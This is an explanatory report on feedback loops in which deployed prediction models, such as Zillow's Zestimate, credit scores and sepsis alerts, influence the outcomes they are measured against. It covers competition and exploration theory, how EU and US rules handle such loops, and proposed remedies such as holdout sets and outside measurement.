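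Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, explained the decision on a call with investors. The business needed to forecast prices three to six months ahead, and Zillow had planned to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even. Instead, it went from a profit margin of 5.8% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Barton blamed a run of extraordinary events in the housing market, including an unprecedented rise in prices. Shortages of workers and materials had also left Zillow holding homes for longer. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to the company. Neither the announcement nor Barton's opening remarks on the call mentioned a feedback loop.

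The size of the losses also suggests other causes. The loop that Malik and Manzoor describe distorts estimates of what a home is worth today, and its errors differ from home to home. If such errors were typically $40,000 and unrelated to one another, their average over 9,680 homes would be only about $400. A mistake that affected most homes at once, such as failing to foresee a turn in the market, better explains an average loss of $25,000. Sellers' choices about which offers to accept could also produce an average loss, but not the unusually high profit two quarters earlier.

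The loop might still have contributed if Zillow judged its pricing by sales that its estimates had influenced, but that is a guess. The losses are evidence against one of Malik and Manzoor's assumptions, because an iBuyer can ignore risk only if its gains and losses are unrelated, and Zillow's were not. Rivals such as Opendoor kept buying homes, so the closure doesn't show that nobody could manage this risk.

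Now that Zillow has stopped iBuying, its main incentive is advertising. Fortune (2022) reported that the division that sells leads to agents was the company's only profitable one in 2021, even though iBuying had brought in most of the revenue. Barton told investors that Zillow would keep investing in the Zestimate and described improving it as "fundamental and foundational" to the company's audience (Inman, 2021). Zillow therefore has a strong reason to reduce the error people can see, which a feedback loop also reduces.

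### Why sellers don't solve the problem themselves

Each seller would benefit from clean data on other people's sales, but usually gains nothing by hiding the estimate for their own home. The benefit to others could be large, because one sale can affect many estimates. Malik and Manzoor found that when a home sold for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rose by $2,000 or more. If hiding an estimate costs the seller $1,000 through a slower sale and makes 25 later estimates more useful by $100 each, homeowners as a group gain $1,500, but the seller who hid the estimate loses $1,000.

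A platform could choose homes at random and pay each seller the $1,000. Johannes Hörner, an economist who studies recommendation systems, suggests subsidies of this kind in the interview *Do you trust recommendations?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2018). Hörner's example is the navigation app Waze, which may benefit from sending one driver down a road it has no data on so that it can advise everyone else. Payment works badly when a company can't tell whether people have tried a product, as with paid film reviews. It should work better for homes, because the sale price is usually on record.

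A website would pay to withhold estimates only if it expected to earn the money back, and some of the benefit would go to its competitors. Where sale prices are public, a competitor can see which listings lack an estimate and train on those sales too. Competitors can also spoil the data, because a buyer who can't find one website's estimate may look at another's, such as Redfin's or Realtor.com's. If the websites learn from the same sales, their errors are probably similar, so a clean holdout set might require several companies to hide their estimates for the same homes.

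### Competition can punish the firm that explores

Competition can put the firm that learns fastest at a disadvantage, as Mansour, Slivkins and Wu (2017) showed in *Competing Bandits*. Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) restated the theory and added simulations in a longer paper with the same main title.

In the basic model, two firms choose among the same options, whose quality is fixed but unknown. Users arrive one at a time, and each picks a firm, which chooses an option for them and observes the result. The firms compete on quality, not price, learn only from their own users, and commit in advance to a method of choosing options. Users know both firms' methods and their own place in the queue, but not what happened to anyone before them.

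A "greedy" firm always gives users the option that looks best so far and never explores on purpose. If users always choose the firm that offers the better expected result, and choose at random when the two firms are equal, being greedy is each firm's safest strategy. Once a firm departs from it while its rival stays greedy, every later user goes to the rival.

Suppose one option is known to satisfy 60% of users. A new one has a 40% chance of satisfying 90% and a 60% chance of satisfying 30%, so it should satisfy 54% on average. A monopolist that tries the new option on 100 users can expect about six fewer satisfied users, but it has a 40% chance of then being able to satisfy 90% of later users. With 10,000 later users, the experiment produces about 1,200 more satisfied users on average. If there is a competitor, the first user due to receive the new option goes to the competitor instead.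 The exploring firm learns nothing, so the next user has the same reason to avoid it.

The result changes if a few users choose a firm at random, perhaps because they don't know the firms' reputations. These users supply the data an exploring firm needs, and a sufficiently better method of learning eventually wins everyone who chooses deliberately. But a firm can beat any method by copying it and sometimes choosing the option that looks best so far instead of exploring. So usually, whatever methods the two firms use, at least one of them would do better by switching.

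Aridor and colleagues also simulated users who judge each firm by its recent average performance. When these users always picked the firm with the better record, the greedy firm often won. Its competitor could fall into a "death spiral", in which poor early results drove users away and left it with less data to learn from. The first firm to enter the market had reason to explore, while a late entrant often did better by being greedy. But the greedy strategy sometimes lost even under strong competition.

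This theory is a weak objection to small holdout sets. Its most extreme result assumes that users notice even the slightest difference in expected quality, and few people would notice 1,000 missing estimates among 104 million. The theory is more relevant to a video site that fills every tenth slot with an experiment. An established leader like Zillow also more closely resembles the theory's first entrant, which does have reason to explore.

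The models also assume that a firm and its users can see how good the service was. This is reasonable for a search engine, whose users know whether they found what they wanted. Users of a property website see only how close its estimate came to the sale price, which the estimate may have influenced. If they reward whichever website looks most accurate, competition will favour websites that influence prices as well as those that predict them accurately.

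### How much experimentation will users accept?

Some experiments work only if people believe what the platform tells them. In *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, Che and Hörner (2017) calculate how much a recommender can experiment before users stop following its advice. In their model, a new product is either good or bad, and users care only about their own experience and don't see what happened to earlier users. The recommender aims for the best outcome for all users over time and can commit to a policy in advance.

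In a simple version, a film has a 50% chance of being good, and people want to watch it only if the chance is at least 60%. Through its own research, the site identifies 20% of good films before release and never mistakes a bad film for a good one. It recommends the films it has identified to everyone. It can also test other new films by recommending them to a random group of users. Users cannot tell which kind of recommendation they have received.

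By Che and Hörner's formula, the site can recommend an untested film to at most 29% of users. At that limit, a recommended film has exactly a 60% chance of being good. If the site recommended untested films to more users than that, users would do better to ignore every recommendation. The limit would rise to 44% if the site's research identified 40% of good films, and it would be zero with no research.

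In the full model, the limit starts near zero when a product comes out, because users doubt that the site can have learned anything yet. It rises as favourable reports become more likely. Learning is therefore slower than if users followed every recommendation. Che and Hörner defend assuming a benevolent recommender by noting that sites funded by subscriptions or advertising need to keep their users happy, but they concede that a site paid by advertisers may recommend too much.

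The theory mainly concerns corrections that mislead someone, such as random errors added to a home-price estimate. A website that added them often might lose its users' trust. Hiding an estimate makes the website less useful but deceives nobody. A company can alter its fraud detector's scores even more freely, because cardholders never see them and don't have to believe them.

### Learning or steering

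A firm can make people more predictable instead of learning to predict them as they are. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) call this steering in *Performative Power*. In their example, a video platform rewards creators for making consistent videos because that makes it easier to predict how many people will watch.

A firm's performative power is the largest average change it could cause in people's data by switching to another of the models available to it:

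P = the largest value, over all available models f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is person u's data now and z_f(u) is what the data would be under model f. For a property website, z(u) could be a home's sale price. If the website could move every estimate by up to 10% and reliance were 15%, its power over sale prices would be 1.5%.

Hardt and colleagues prove that this power limits what a firm can gain from steering:

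error after ordinary training ≤ lowest error achievable with steering + 4LP

Both errors are averages over the data that arise once the model is in use, and L is the most the measured error can change per unit change in the data. The result applies to firms that want accurate predictions, and assumes that L is finite. A firm with no performative power gains nothing from steering, so it has no reason to prefer steering to learning. The result doesn't imply that a powerful firm will steer, or even that it would gain much by doing so. In the housing example, L is 1 if the website measures its error as a percentage of the price, so the limit is 6 percentage points. That is nearly as large as Zillow's entire claimed error of 6.9%, so the limit is too loose to show whether the website would gain much from steering.

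A property website could steer prices toward its estimates simply by displaying them more prominently. If reliance on the estimates rose from 15% to 50% as a result, the website's stated error would fall by 41% with no change to the algorithm. Managers who judge their staff by the stated error might reward this as an improvement. The studies of Zillow contain no evidence that the company has done this on purpose.

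Competition can remove a platform's power to steer its users. Hardt and colleagues, who call this performative power, study two firms that offer the same service and accept everyone above a cut-off score. Users improve their scores if it is worth the effort, and always choose the firm that leaves them better off. In equilibrium, neither firm has any performative power. Strong competition can therefore discourage steering as well as exploration, although the two results come from different models. Hardt and colleagues' model fits the housing market badly, because a seller who switches websites is still affected by the estimate that buyers see on Zillow.

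Competition doesn't necessarily end the feedback loop either. Hardt and colleagues also consider a market in which many firms measure error in the same way and each user picks one firm at random. Each firm has so little influence that it treats the data as given, but together the firms influence people as much as a monopolist would. As the number of firms grows, the market approaches a performatively stable point, which is where naive retraining settles if it converges. In the hospital example, if a thousand companies each scored a thousandth of the patients and trained on everyone's records, their scores could still settle at 30% instead of the untreated risk of 50%. A company that withheld its own scores would keep only a thousandth of the data free of the scores' influence.

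### Firms that pay for their own mistakes

A lender has a more direct reason to explore. Suppose it would normally refuse 10,000 applicants a year, but approves 500 of them at random as an experiment. It earns $600 on each loan that is repaid and loses $3,000 on each default. If 30% of the 500 default, the experiment costs $240,000.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 belong to a group that defaults only 5% of the time. About 50 of them will be in the experiment, and two or three will default, rather than the 15 the lender would have expected. Lending to the whole group would earn $420,000 a year. But the lender may have to wait years for the results. If no such group exists, it will have spent $240,000 to confirm that its cut-off was about right.

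Even so, the lender's interests differ from those of its applicants, and a lender that explores for profit will correct only the errors that cost it money. In this example, the lender breaks even when one borrower in six defaults. If a group defaults 20% of the time, four in five of its members would repay, but the lender would lose money on the group as a whole and has no commercial reason to lend to it.

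In the best-documented cases of voluntary exploration, the companies could turn better decisions into revenue and learned the results within weeks. Stripe let through some payments that its model would have blocked, and Microsoft randomised the minimum score for advertisements on Bing. These accounts date from 2018 and 2012, so either company may have changed its practice by 2026. Hospitals have less to gain financially from better predictions, since most of the benefit goes to future patients. This may help explain why holdout sets are not yet standard in medicine.

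### Reputation, liability and existing experiments

Malik and Manzoor list reputational damage, the threat of regulation and ethics as possible reasons for a platform to correct the loop. Reputation is a weak safeguard at first, because people judge an estimate by the sale price. As people rely more on the estimates, estimates and sale prices move closer together and obvious mistakes become rarer, so the platform's reputation can improve while its stated error becomes more misleading.

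The damage may come suddenly. Malik and Manzoor suggest that if homes in a small part of the market stay overpriced for long enough, sellers will fail to find buyers and stop trusting the estimate. In their simulation, overconfidence builds up and collapses in cycles, which are more severe when 90% of people use the algorithm than when 40% do. They expect experts to be able to spot a 5% error lasting one to three years, but note that managers of securitised home loans failed to recognise the 2004–06 housing bubble.

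Legal liability could make a company more or less willing to adopt these corrections. The risk of lawsuits might persuade it to report its error honestly. But a company that measures its true error and keeps publishing a smaller figure may be in a worse legal position than one that never checked, so cautious lawyers might advise against measuring it.

A company's most practical reason to adopt a holdout set may be to learn whether its predictions are worth the expense. Aridor and colleagues note that online platforms routinely run A/B tests, and that testing another version of a product costs almost nothing once the infrastructure exists. A property website could hide the estimates for some homes to find out whether estimates attract visitors, and use those homes' sale prices to measure its true error. Fu and colleagues found that Zillow already hides some estimates that conflict with asking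 prices, so withholding some estimates can be commercially acceptable.

However, the website would have to randomise homes, rather than visitors as it normally does, and hide the chosen homes' estimates from everyone. If an A/B test shows half of the visitors an estimate for every home, every home is exposed and none of the sales provide clean data.

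## What do existing rules require?

A firm that gains little from correcting a feedback loop might still do so if the law required it. As of December 2026, the closest thing to such a law is a clause in the European Union's AI Act, and that clause will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. US regulators' standards for home valuations, bank models and medical software call for accuracy and testing but mostly let firms decide which outcomes to test against.

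### The feedback-loop clause in the AI Act

The AI Act places its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include credit-scoring systems and many medical devices. Article 15, which covers accuracy and robustness, has a clause on high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release (the full text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page). Developers must eliminate the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect the system's later input, or reduce it "as far as possible", and must address any remaining feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

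*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that a system's provider must comply with Article 15. The provider is usually the company that sells the system, not the hospital or bank that uses it. A vendor can build software that withholds scores from a random holdout set of patients, but a hospital has to agree to use it. A bank that builds its own credit score is both provider and user.

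#### Does yearly retraining count?

It is unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if analysts refit it once a year. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only software that adjusts itself while in use. The Act's definition of an AI system, quoted by Nolte and colleagues, mentions "adaptiveness after deployment", which describes self-adjusting software better than a yearly refit. In the Act's preamble, as published on AI Act Explorer, the word "learn" appears in quotation marks without an explanation.

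The purpose of the clause supports a broader reading. In the hospital example from the first section, separate refits lowered the score from 50% to 30%, and automatic nightly refits would have lowered it to the same level. A cautious provider would assume that the clause covers periodic retraining.

Even on the narrow reading, the Act requires providers, when they retrain, to detect, prevent and correct biases in their data that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This duty could cover a loop that makes a sepsis score too low, but it would not cover one that only makes a credit score less profitable.

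#### Which outputs are "biased"?

The clause does not define bias. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is wrong on average, so a score of 30% for patients whose untreated risk is 50% is biased. In everyday and legal use, bias often means unfairness between groups, so a score that is equally wrong for everyone might not count as biased.

Neither meaning fits the score of 50% that started the hospital's loop, because that score was correct. It contaminated the next round of data because doctors acted on it, as the hospital wanted them to. A provider could therefore argue that the original score was not biased and that the clause did not apply to it. The word "possibly" weakens this argument, because no provider can be certain that its outputs are free of bias.

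"Input" is ambiguous too. In machine learning, it normally means the features a model uses to make a prediction, whereas in most of the loops described so far, the prediction changes the outcome. But the clause is about systems that learn, which take in outcomes as well as features, so a regulator would probably read "input" to include both.

#### How far is "as far as possible"?

Taken literally, this standard is demanding. Almost any lender could approve one in every hundred applicants it would otherwise refuse, and the clause makes no exception for cost, so a lender that never does this has not reduced the feedback loop as far as possible. However, the same reading would require hospitals to withhold sepsis alerts for randomly chosen patients, which Chislett and colleagues consider a gross violation of research ethics. Regulators are therefore likely to interpret the phrase as requiring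 only what is reasonable.

The clause does not require a provider to measure how strong a feedback loop is. A provider could record which version of the model made each prediction, give less weight to outcomes that the predictions influenced, and call these its mitigation measures without finding out how much error remained.

### What the AI Act requires on accuracy

Providers of high-risk systems must also include the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 15 does not specify which outcomes they should measure accuracy against. Once the hospital's score had settled, its provider could truthfully report that the predicted and observed risks were both 30%. The accuracy statement may describe the system's overall performance, so a doctor might learn nothing from it about how uncertain a particular patient's score is.

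Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, which could make matters worse. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act defines neither "consistent" performance nor "lifecycle". Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a useful medical model should lose its calibration. If a regulator treated this loss as inconsistent performance, the easiest remedy would be naive retraining, which would restore the match between predictions and outcomes by making the predictions wrong.

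Robustness tests may not reveal the problem either. Nolte and colleagues describe feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use come to differ from its training data. But a provider that looked for such shifts would find none once the hospital's score had stabilized.

The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release, which the preamble calls "key" to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. But a monitoring plan based on observed accuracy has the same weakness as the accuracy statement, because the model may have influenced the outcomes it is measured against.

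### Later deadlines and missing standards

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to two later dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices

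The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act states general aims and relies on standards bodies to work out the details. A provider that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to have complied. Nolte and colleagues report that the European Commission asked two European standards bodies to finish their work, which included robustness, by 30 April 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, many of the standards and guidelines were still in development when the amendment took effect. In practice, the drafters of the robustness standard will largely decide what "as far as possible" means.

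The amendment also dropped a planned binding template for monitoring after release. Providers still need a monitoring plan, but the Commission will now publish only guidance and a template, due by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. That deadline falls three months before the duties of credit-score providers begin.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendment does not specify whether retraining counts as such a change. Suppose a lender launches a credit score in 2026 and refits it every January, using the same features and algorithm. If refitting does not count, the feedback-loop clause may never apply to this score, however often the lender retrains it on its own results. If it does count, the score will become subject to every high-risk requirement at once when it is refitted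 in January 2028. That would give the lender a reason to stop retraining, which avoids the loop but lets the score go out of date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### Which examples count as high-risk?

The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* in May 2026 and appears not to have adopted a final version by late 2026. The draft presents its examples as clarifications, not as a complete list.

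Credit scoring is the clearest case. The law firm William Fry reports that the draft covers scores for consumer loans and mortgages, including scores the lender buys from another company. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a credit check falls within the category only if it affects access to an essential service, such as housing or a bank account. A score used only for premium credit cards would therefore fall outside it.

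Two exceptions matter for feedback loops. William Fry notes that systems used only for pricing are not high-risk, yet a prediction of default can cause a default by raising the borrower's interest rate. This exception may be narrow in practice, because a bank usually has to assess a borrower before it can price the loan by risk. *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (DLA Piper, 2026) describes an exception for fraud detection, which would cover a system like Stripe's.

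| Example | High-risk under the AI Act? | Clause applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score for loans or mortgages | Yes | December 2027 |
| System used only to price loans | Probably not | – |
| Payment-fraud detector | Probably not | – |
| Sepsis or pre-eclampsia score | Yes, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | August 2028 |
| Forecast of where crime will occur | Unclear | December 2027, if at all |
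| Home-price estimate shown to the public | Almost certainly not | – |
| Video recommendations | Probably not | – |

It is unclear whether Annex III covers crime forecasts. Law enforcement is one of its areas, but most of the uses listed there involve assessing individual people, and the software that Ensign and colleagues studied assesses neighbourhoods.

A consumer home-price estimate describes a property, not a person's creditworthiness, and fits none of the other areas in Annex III. A European website that published something like the Zestimate would therefore have no duty under the clause, even if every buyer and seller relied on it. A mortgage lender's valuation model might fall under Annex III if it were part of a system that assesses borrowers.

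The amendment allows developers of systems outside the high-risk group, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". It states that this permission does not oblige them to look for bias.

### The US rule on automated valuation models

The United States has a rule specifically for automated valuation models. Six federal agencies issued it in 2024 to carry out part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and it took effect on 1 October 2025. The FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) summary lists five aims for the controls that institutions must adopt:

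- a high level of confidence in the estimates
- protection against manipulation of data
- avoidance of conflicts of interest
- random sample testing and reviews
- compliance with anti-discrimination law

The rule binds mortgage originators, such as banks, and secondary market issuers, which package mortgages into securities. It covers the models they use to value a borrower's main home when they decide on a loan or carry out certain securitisations. According to *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024), some commenters wanted the rule to cover any valuation of a main home, and others wanted it to apply to the companies that develop the models. The agencies kept the statute's narrower definition and said that lenders could work with their vendors to comply. The rule also excludes models that lenders use only to monitor existing loans.

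The rule therefore does not cover the Zestimate on a public web page. If a lender used the same algorithm to value a home for a mortgage, the lender would have to ensure that the algorithm met the standards, but Zillow would not become responsible for the estimate it shows buyers.

Public estimates can still affect the models that the rule covers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, sometimes waive the requirement for a human appraisal. For a purchase, the lender submits the agreed price, and the company checks it with its own software, which may include an automated valuation model. Suppose similar homes are worth $200,000 each, a popular website values them at $220,000, and reliance is 0.5, roughly what Malik and Manzoor measured for the cheapest homes. The homes will sell for $210,000. A mortgage company's model trained on these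 sales will also value the next such home at $210,000, so the price will pass the check.

Random sample testing would not catch this error. Choosing test cases at random stops an institution from picking the ones that make its model look good, but the sampled homes would still have sold for $210,000. A human appraiser might not catch it either, because appraisers also look at recent sales of similar homes.

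A lender could test its model on homes that had no public estimate, but the rule's five standards do not require this. The agencies chose to let institutions design controls that suit their size and risks. Most commenters supported this flexibility, which keeps costs down for small lenders. The flexibility also means that a "high level of confidence" has no fixed numerical meaning, and that two lenders with equally accurate models could test them in different ways.

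### Guidance for bank models

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced regulators' 2011 guidance on how US banks should manage the risks of their models. The Federal Reserve wrote the new version with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

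The new guidance is advisory and aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of models amounts to an unsafe practice or breaks a law. The guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models, such as credit scores, but not generative AI.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's outputs with "corresponding real-world outcomes". If the two persistently differ by more than the bank's own limit, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance does not cover outcomes that the model itself influenced.

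This could lead a careful bank into naive retraining. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 20% of a group of struggling borrowers will default. The bank offers everyone with a predicted risk above 15% a gentler repayment plan, and only 12% default. Outcomes analysis shows an error of 8 percentage points, so the bank recalibrates the model to 12%. The next similar group falls below the cut-off, so the bank doesn't offer them the plan, and 20% default.

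Outcomes analysis also can't detect errors hidden by selective labels, because refused applicants have no outcomes to compare with the predictions. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples are a bank's own losses and mistakes. When a bank wrongly refuses an applicant, it loses only the profit it would have made.

A bank's validators could still raise feedback loops under other parts of the guidance. It recommends examining a model's assumptions, its limits and the choice of data, and having independent experts challenge all three. An expert who knew about feedback loops would have good reason to ask how the bank had obtained its outcomes, although the guidance does not prompt anyone to do so.

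### Planned updates to medical software

US medical regulation deals with retraining more directly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, covers software that uses AI in its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer can have future updates approved in advance as part of a plan, then release them without a new application each time.

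Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's three parts: the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their effects. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's usual statement that its guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities.

Such a plan can prevent a feedback loop or create one. Suppose the manufacturer of the hospital's score plans to refit it every year and release the new version if its predictions are within 2 percentage points of the risks observed in the latest records. The first refit would pass this test even though its true error is 33 points. The FDA might not review the update, because it has already approved the method.

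The same plan could instead commit the manufacturer to validating each update on patients whose doctors had not seen a score. The FDA could examine that design before the first update, when the manufacturer also needs to arrange a holdout set. None of the plan's three parts specifically checks for the model's own influence, so whether the plan includes such a check depends largely on whether the manufacturer or the reviewer thinks of it.

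### Large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act covers some of the recommendation systems that the AI Act leaves out. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these companies must assess whether their services create "systemic" risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. They must reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. If an AI system is part of such a platform, regulators are to start with these assessments and audits, according to the preamble to the EU's 2026 amendment of the AI Act.

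A feedback loop matters under these rules only if it contributes to a systemic risk. For example, a video site would have to address a loop in which its recommender showed teenagers ever more extreme dieting videos because it was learning from views its own recommendations had caused. The site would not have to address a loop that only made the recommender worse at predicting what people enjoy. Few property websites serve a market large enough to reach 45 million users.

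The Digital Services Act also lets outsiders look for feedback loops. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request a large platform's internal data to study systemic risks. Records of the platform's own randomised experiments would be especially useful, because they could show how strongly recommendations affect what people watch. But researchers can only request existing data, so they can't make a platform randomise its recommendations or withhold them from anyone.

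Large platforms must also offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use personal profiles. The people who choose this version can't serve as a holdout set because, like sellers who hide their home's estimate, they differ from other users. They may also still watch videos that became popular because the profile-based version promoted them.

| Rule | Whom it addresses | What it requires or advises | Check for influenced test outcomes? |
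|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, accuracy (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Consistent accuracy, stated in the instructions | No |
| AI Act, feedback loops (same dates) | Providers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" | Reduce loops and mitigate the rest | Implied, but no test specified |
| US valuation rule (since October 2025) | Mortgage originators and secondary market issuers | High confidence and random sample testing | Not among the five standards |
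| US bank guidance (since April 2026) | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Compare predictions with real outcomes | No |
| FDA change plans (final guidance August 2025) | Makers of medical devices that use AI | A method for validating each planned update | Not a separate part of the plan |
| Digital Services Act (in force) | Very large platforms and search engines | Yearly risk assessment and audit | No, though a loop can count as a risk |

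## What could policymakers add, and at what cost?

Malik and Manzoor expect that regulators may eventually have to enforce controls on pricing models, as they do for asset-pricing models in finance, but leave the design of such policies to future research. Researchers have proposed one of the five measures below, outside measurement, for competition cases. Another, limiting training data, appears in a US antitrust settlement, but for a different purpose. The rest is inference from the correction methods in earlier sections and is untested as regulation.

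An imagined home-price platform illustrates what each measure would involve. It displays estimates for 10 million homes, of which 400,000 sell each year, and people's reliance on the estimates is 15%. The platform reports a median error of 6.8%, measured on sales whose buyers and sellers could see the estimates. If nobody had seen them, the median error would be 8.0%. On a $400,000 home, those errors are about $27,000 and $32,000.

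### Publish the error on unexposed cases

Existing accuracy rules mostly let a firm test its model on outcomes that the model influenced. A disclosure rule could require two figures side by side, one for exposed cases and one for unexposed cases, each with the number of cases and a margin of error. The imagined platform would publish 6.8% and 8.0%. If the rule applied to every large platform, none would look worse than its rivals just because it reported both figures.

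A firm with no unexposed cases would have to say so next to its accuracy figure. That would cost almost nothing, and it may be the most a regulator could reasonably demand for a sepsis alert. A hospital choosing between two scores would at least know which accuracy figures to distrust.

Where sale prices are public, a regulator could check both figures by comparing the platform's log of estimates with the sale records. In states such as Texas, where sellers need not disclose prices, the regulator would need the platform's price data.

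The main difficulty is that no home is completely unexposed, because buyers can look up the estimates for its neighbours. An official figure that is still too low could give false reassurance. But if a hidden estimate kept 5% of the weight in people's valuations, the platform would measure an error of 7.6%, much closer to 8.0% than the figure it publishes now. The rule could require the platform to report the error as "at least 7.6%".

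### Require large firms to keep some cases unexposed

Disclosure achieves little if firms have no cases unexposed to their predictions to measure, and many firms have no commercial reason to create them. A regulator could therefore require firms above a certain market share to maintain a holdout set or use exploration.

A size threshold makes sense for home prices because the number of sales needed to measure an error hardly depends on the size of the platform. About 1,000 sales with hidden estimates would measure the 8.0% error to within roughly 0.6 percentage points. The platform can't know which homes will sell, so it would have to hide the estimates for 25,000 homes, or 0.25% of its total, to get 1,000 sales a year. It should hide them for some months before counting any sales, since owners may remember an old estimate. A platform with only 250,000 homes would have to hide the same number,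 or one in ten.

The regulator could choose by lottery which homes have their estimates hidden, and check compliance by opening those homes' web pages. Using the same lottery for all the large platforms in a market would stop buyers from finding a similar estimate on a rival website. Smaller rivals could test their own algorithms on the same sales.

Lenders would instead approve some applicants at random and record each applicant's chance of approval. If a lender records a 5% chance for each of 10,000 applicants, it should approve about 500 of them. A fair lottery would rarely approve fewer than 450 or more than 550, so a number outside that range would justify an investigation.

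Critics could fairly object that the state would be forcing firms to treat some people worse than they otherwise would. In the earlier lending example, 150 of the 500 experimental borrowers would default, which could damage their finances as well as the lender's. The rule could cap the size of experimental loans and require lenders to forgive the unpaid balance, and a platform could compensate sellers. But money can't undo the harm to a patient whose doctors never received a sepsis alert, so the rule should exempt predictions whose absence could quickly cause serious injury.

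Market share is also a crude measure of influence. A company with 2% of the national market for medical software may still score every patient in one hospital. Fybish and Susnjak propose a grid that helps developers choose how strongly to intervene, based on how much a model influences outcomes and how serious the consequences are. A regulator could set its threshold by the same two criteria, although they did not design the grid as a legal test.

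### Let outsiders measure a platform's influence

A firm that measures its own influence has an incentive to find that it is small. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt showed in *An engine not a camera* (2024) that outsiders can run a randomised experiment on a search engine without its cooperation.

They built a Chrome extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each search, it chose at random whether to leave the page unchanged, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. It added about 40 milliseconds to each search and recorded the position of each click, but not the search terms or the websites visited. They kept the changes small because an earlier experiment on Bing, part of a European Commission investigation, ended after a week when larger changes made the results noticeably worse.

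The study ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants. It collected 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after the researchers removed each person's first four days and some unreliable records. Almost 99% were on Google:

| Change to Google's page | Effect on the result that Google ranked first |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | Share of clicks fell from 43% to 24% |
| Moved down two places | Share of clicks fell by 27 percentage points, to about 16% |
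| Moved down one place, with advertisements and shopping boxes added above or beside it | 66% fewer clicks |

The last row covers only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The researchers created the comparison by hiding the boxes and advertisements for some of these searches.

In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. If a search engine learned from clicks alone, the clicks could therefore support several different rankings, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe these rankings as close to performatively stable. Quality still mattered, since Google's first choice drew more clicks in first place than lower-ranked results did when moved there.

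#### Could a regulator use this?

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed the experiment with a real case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The researchers imagine a rival shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them while it ranks first or second. They assume that a small rearrangement of the results costs the site 53% of its clicks in those positions, less than the 66% they measured for the top result. Multiplying the three figures suggests that Google could divert about 30% of the site's visitors.

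This evidence is strong enough to justify an investigation, but probably not to settle one. The participants were people the researchers knew or had emailed, so a regulator would need a more representative panel. The Bing results rest on only about 600 searches. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also acknowledge that how the method would fit into existing law is an open question. The experiment measures a company's ability to steer people, not whether the company has abused that ability or whether its model learns from the result.

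Other data can sometimes replace an experiment. Hardt and colleagues used an earlier study of search advertising to calculate that an advertisement in the top position gets 21% more clicks than it would in the second.

A browser extension would be a poor tool for studying how estimates affect home prices, because it can change what one buyer sees, but the sale price also depends on the seller, the agents and other buyers, who would still see the original estimate. Outsiders can instead treat a platform's algorithm updates as natural experiments, as Malik and Manzoor did to measure reliance on Zillow's estimates. A regulator could make such studies easier by requiring platforms to keep a public archive of every displayed estimate and the date of each algorithm update. Researchers could check the archive against their own snapshots of the platform's pages.

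With a holdout set, they could also compare the errors on hidden and visible estimates. For the imagined platform, an error of 8.0% on hidden estimates and 6.8% on visible ones implies a reliance of 15%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points if no estimates leak into the hidden group.

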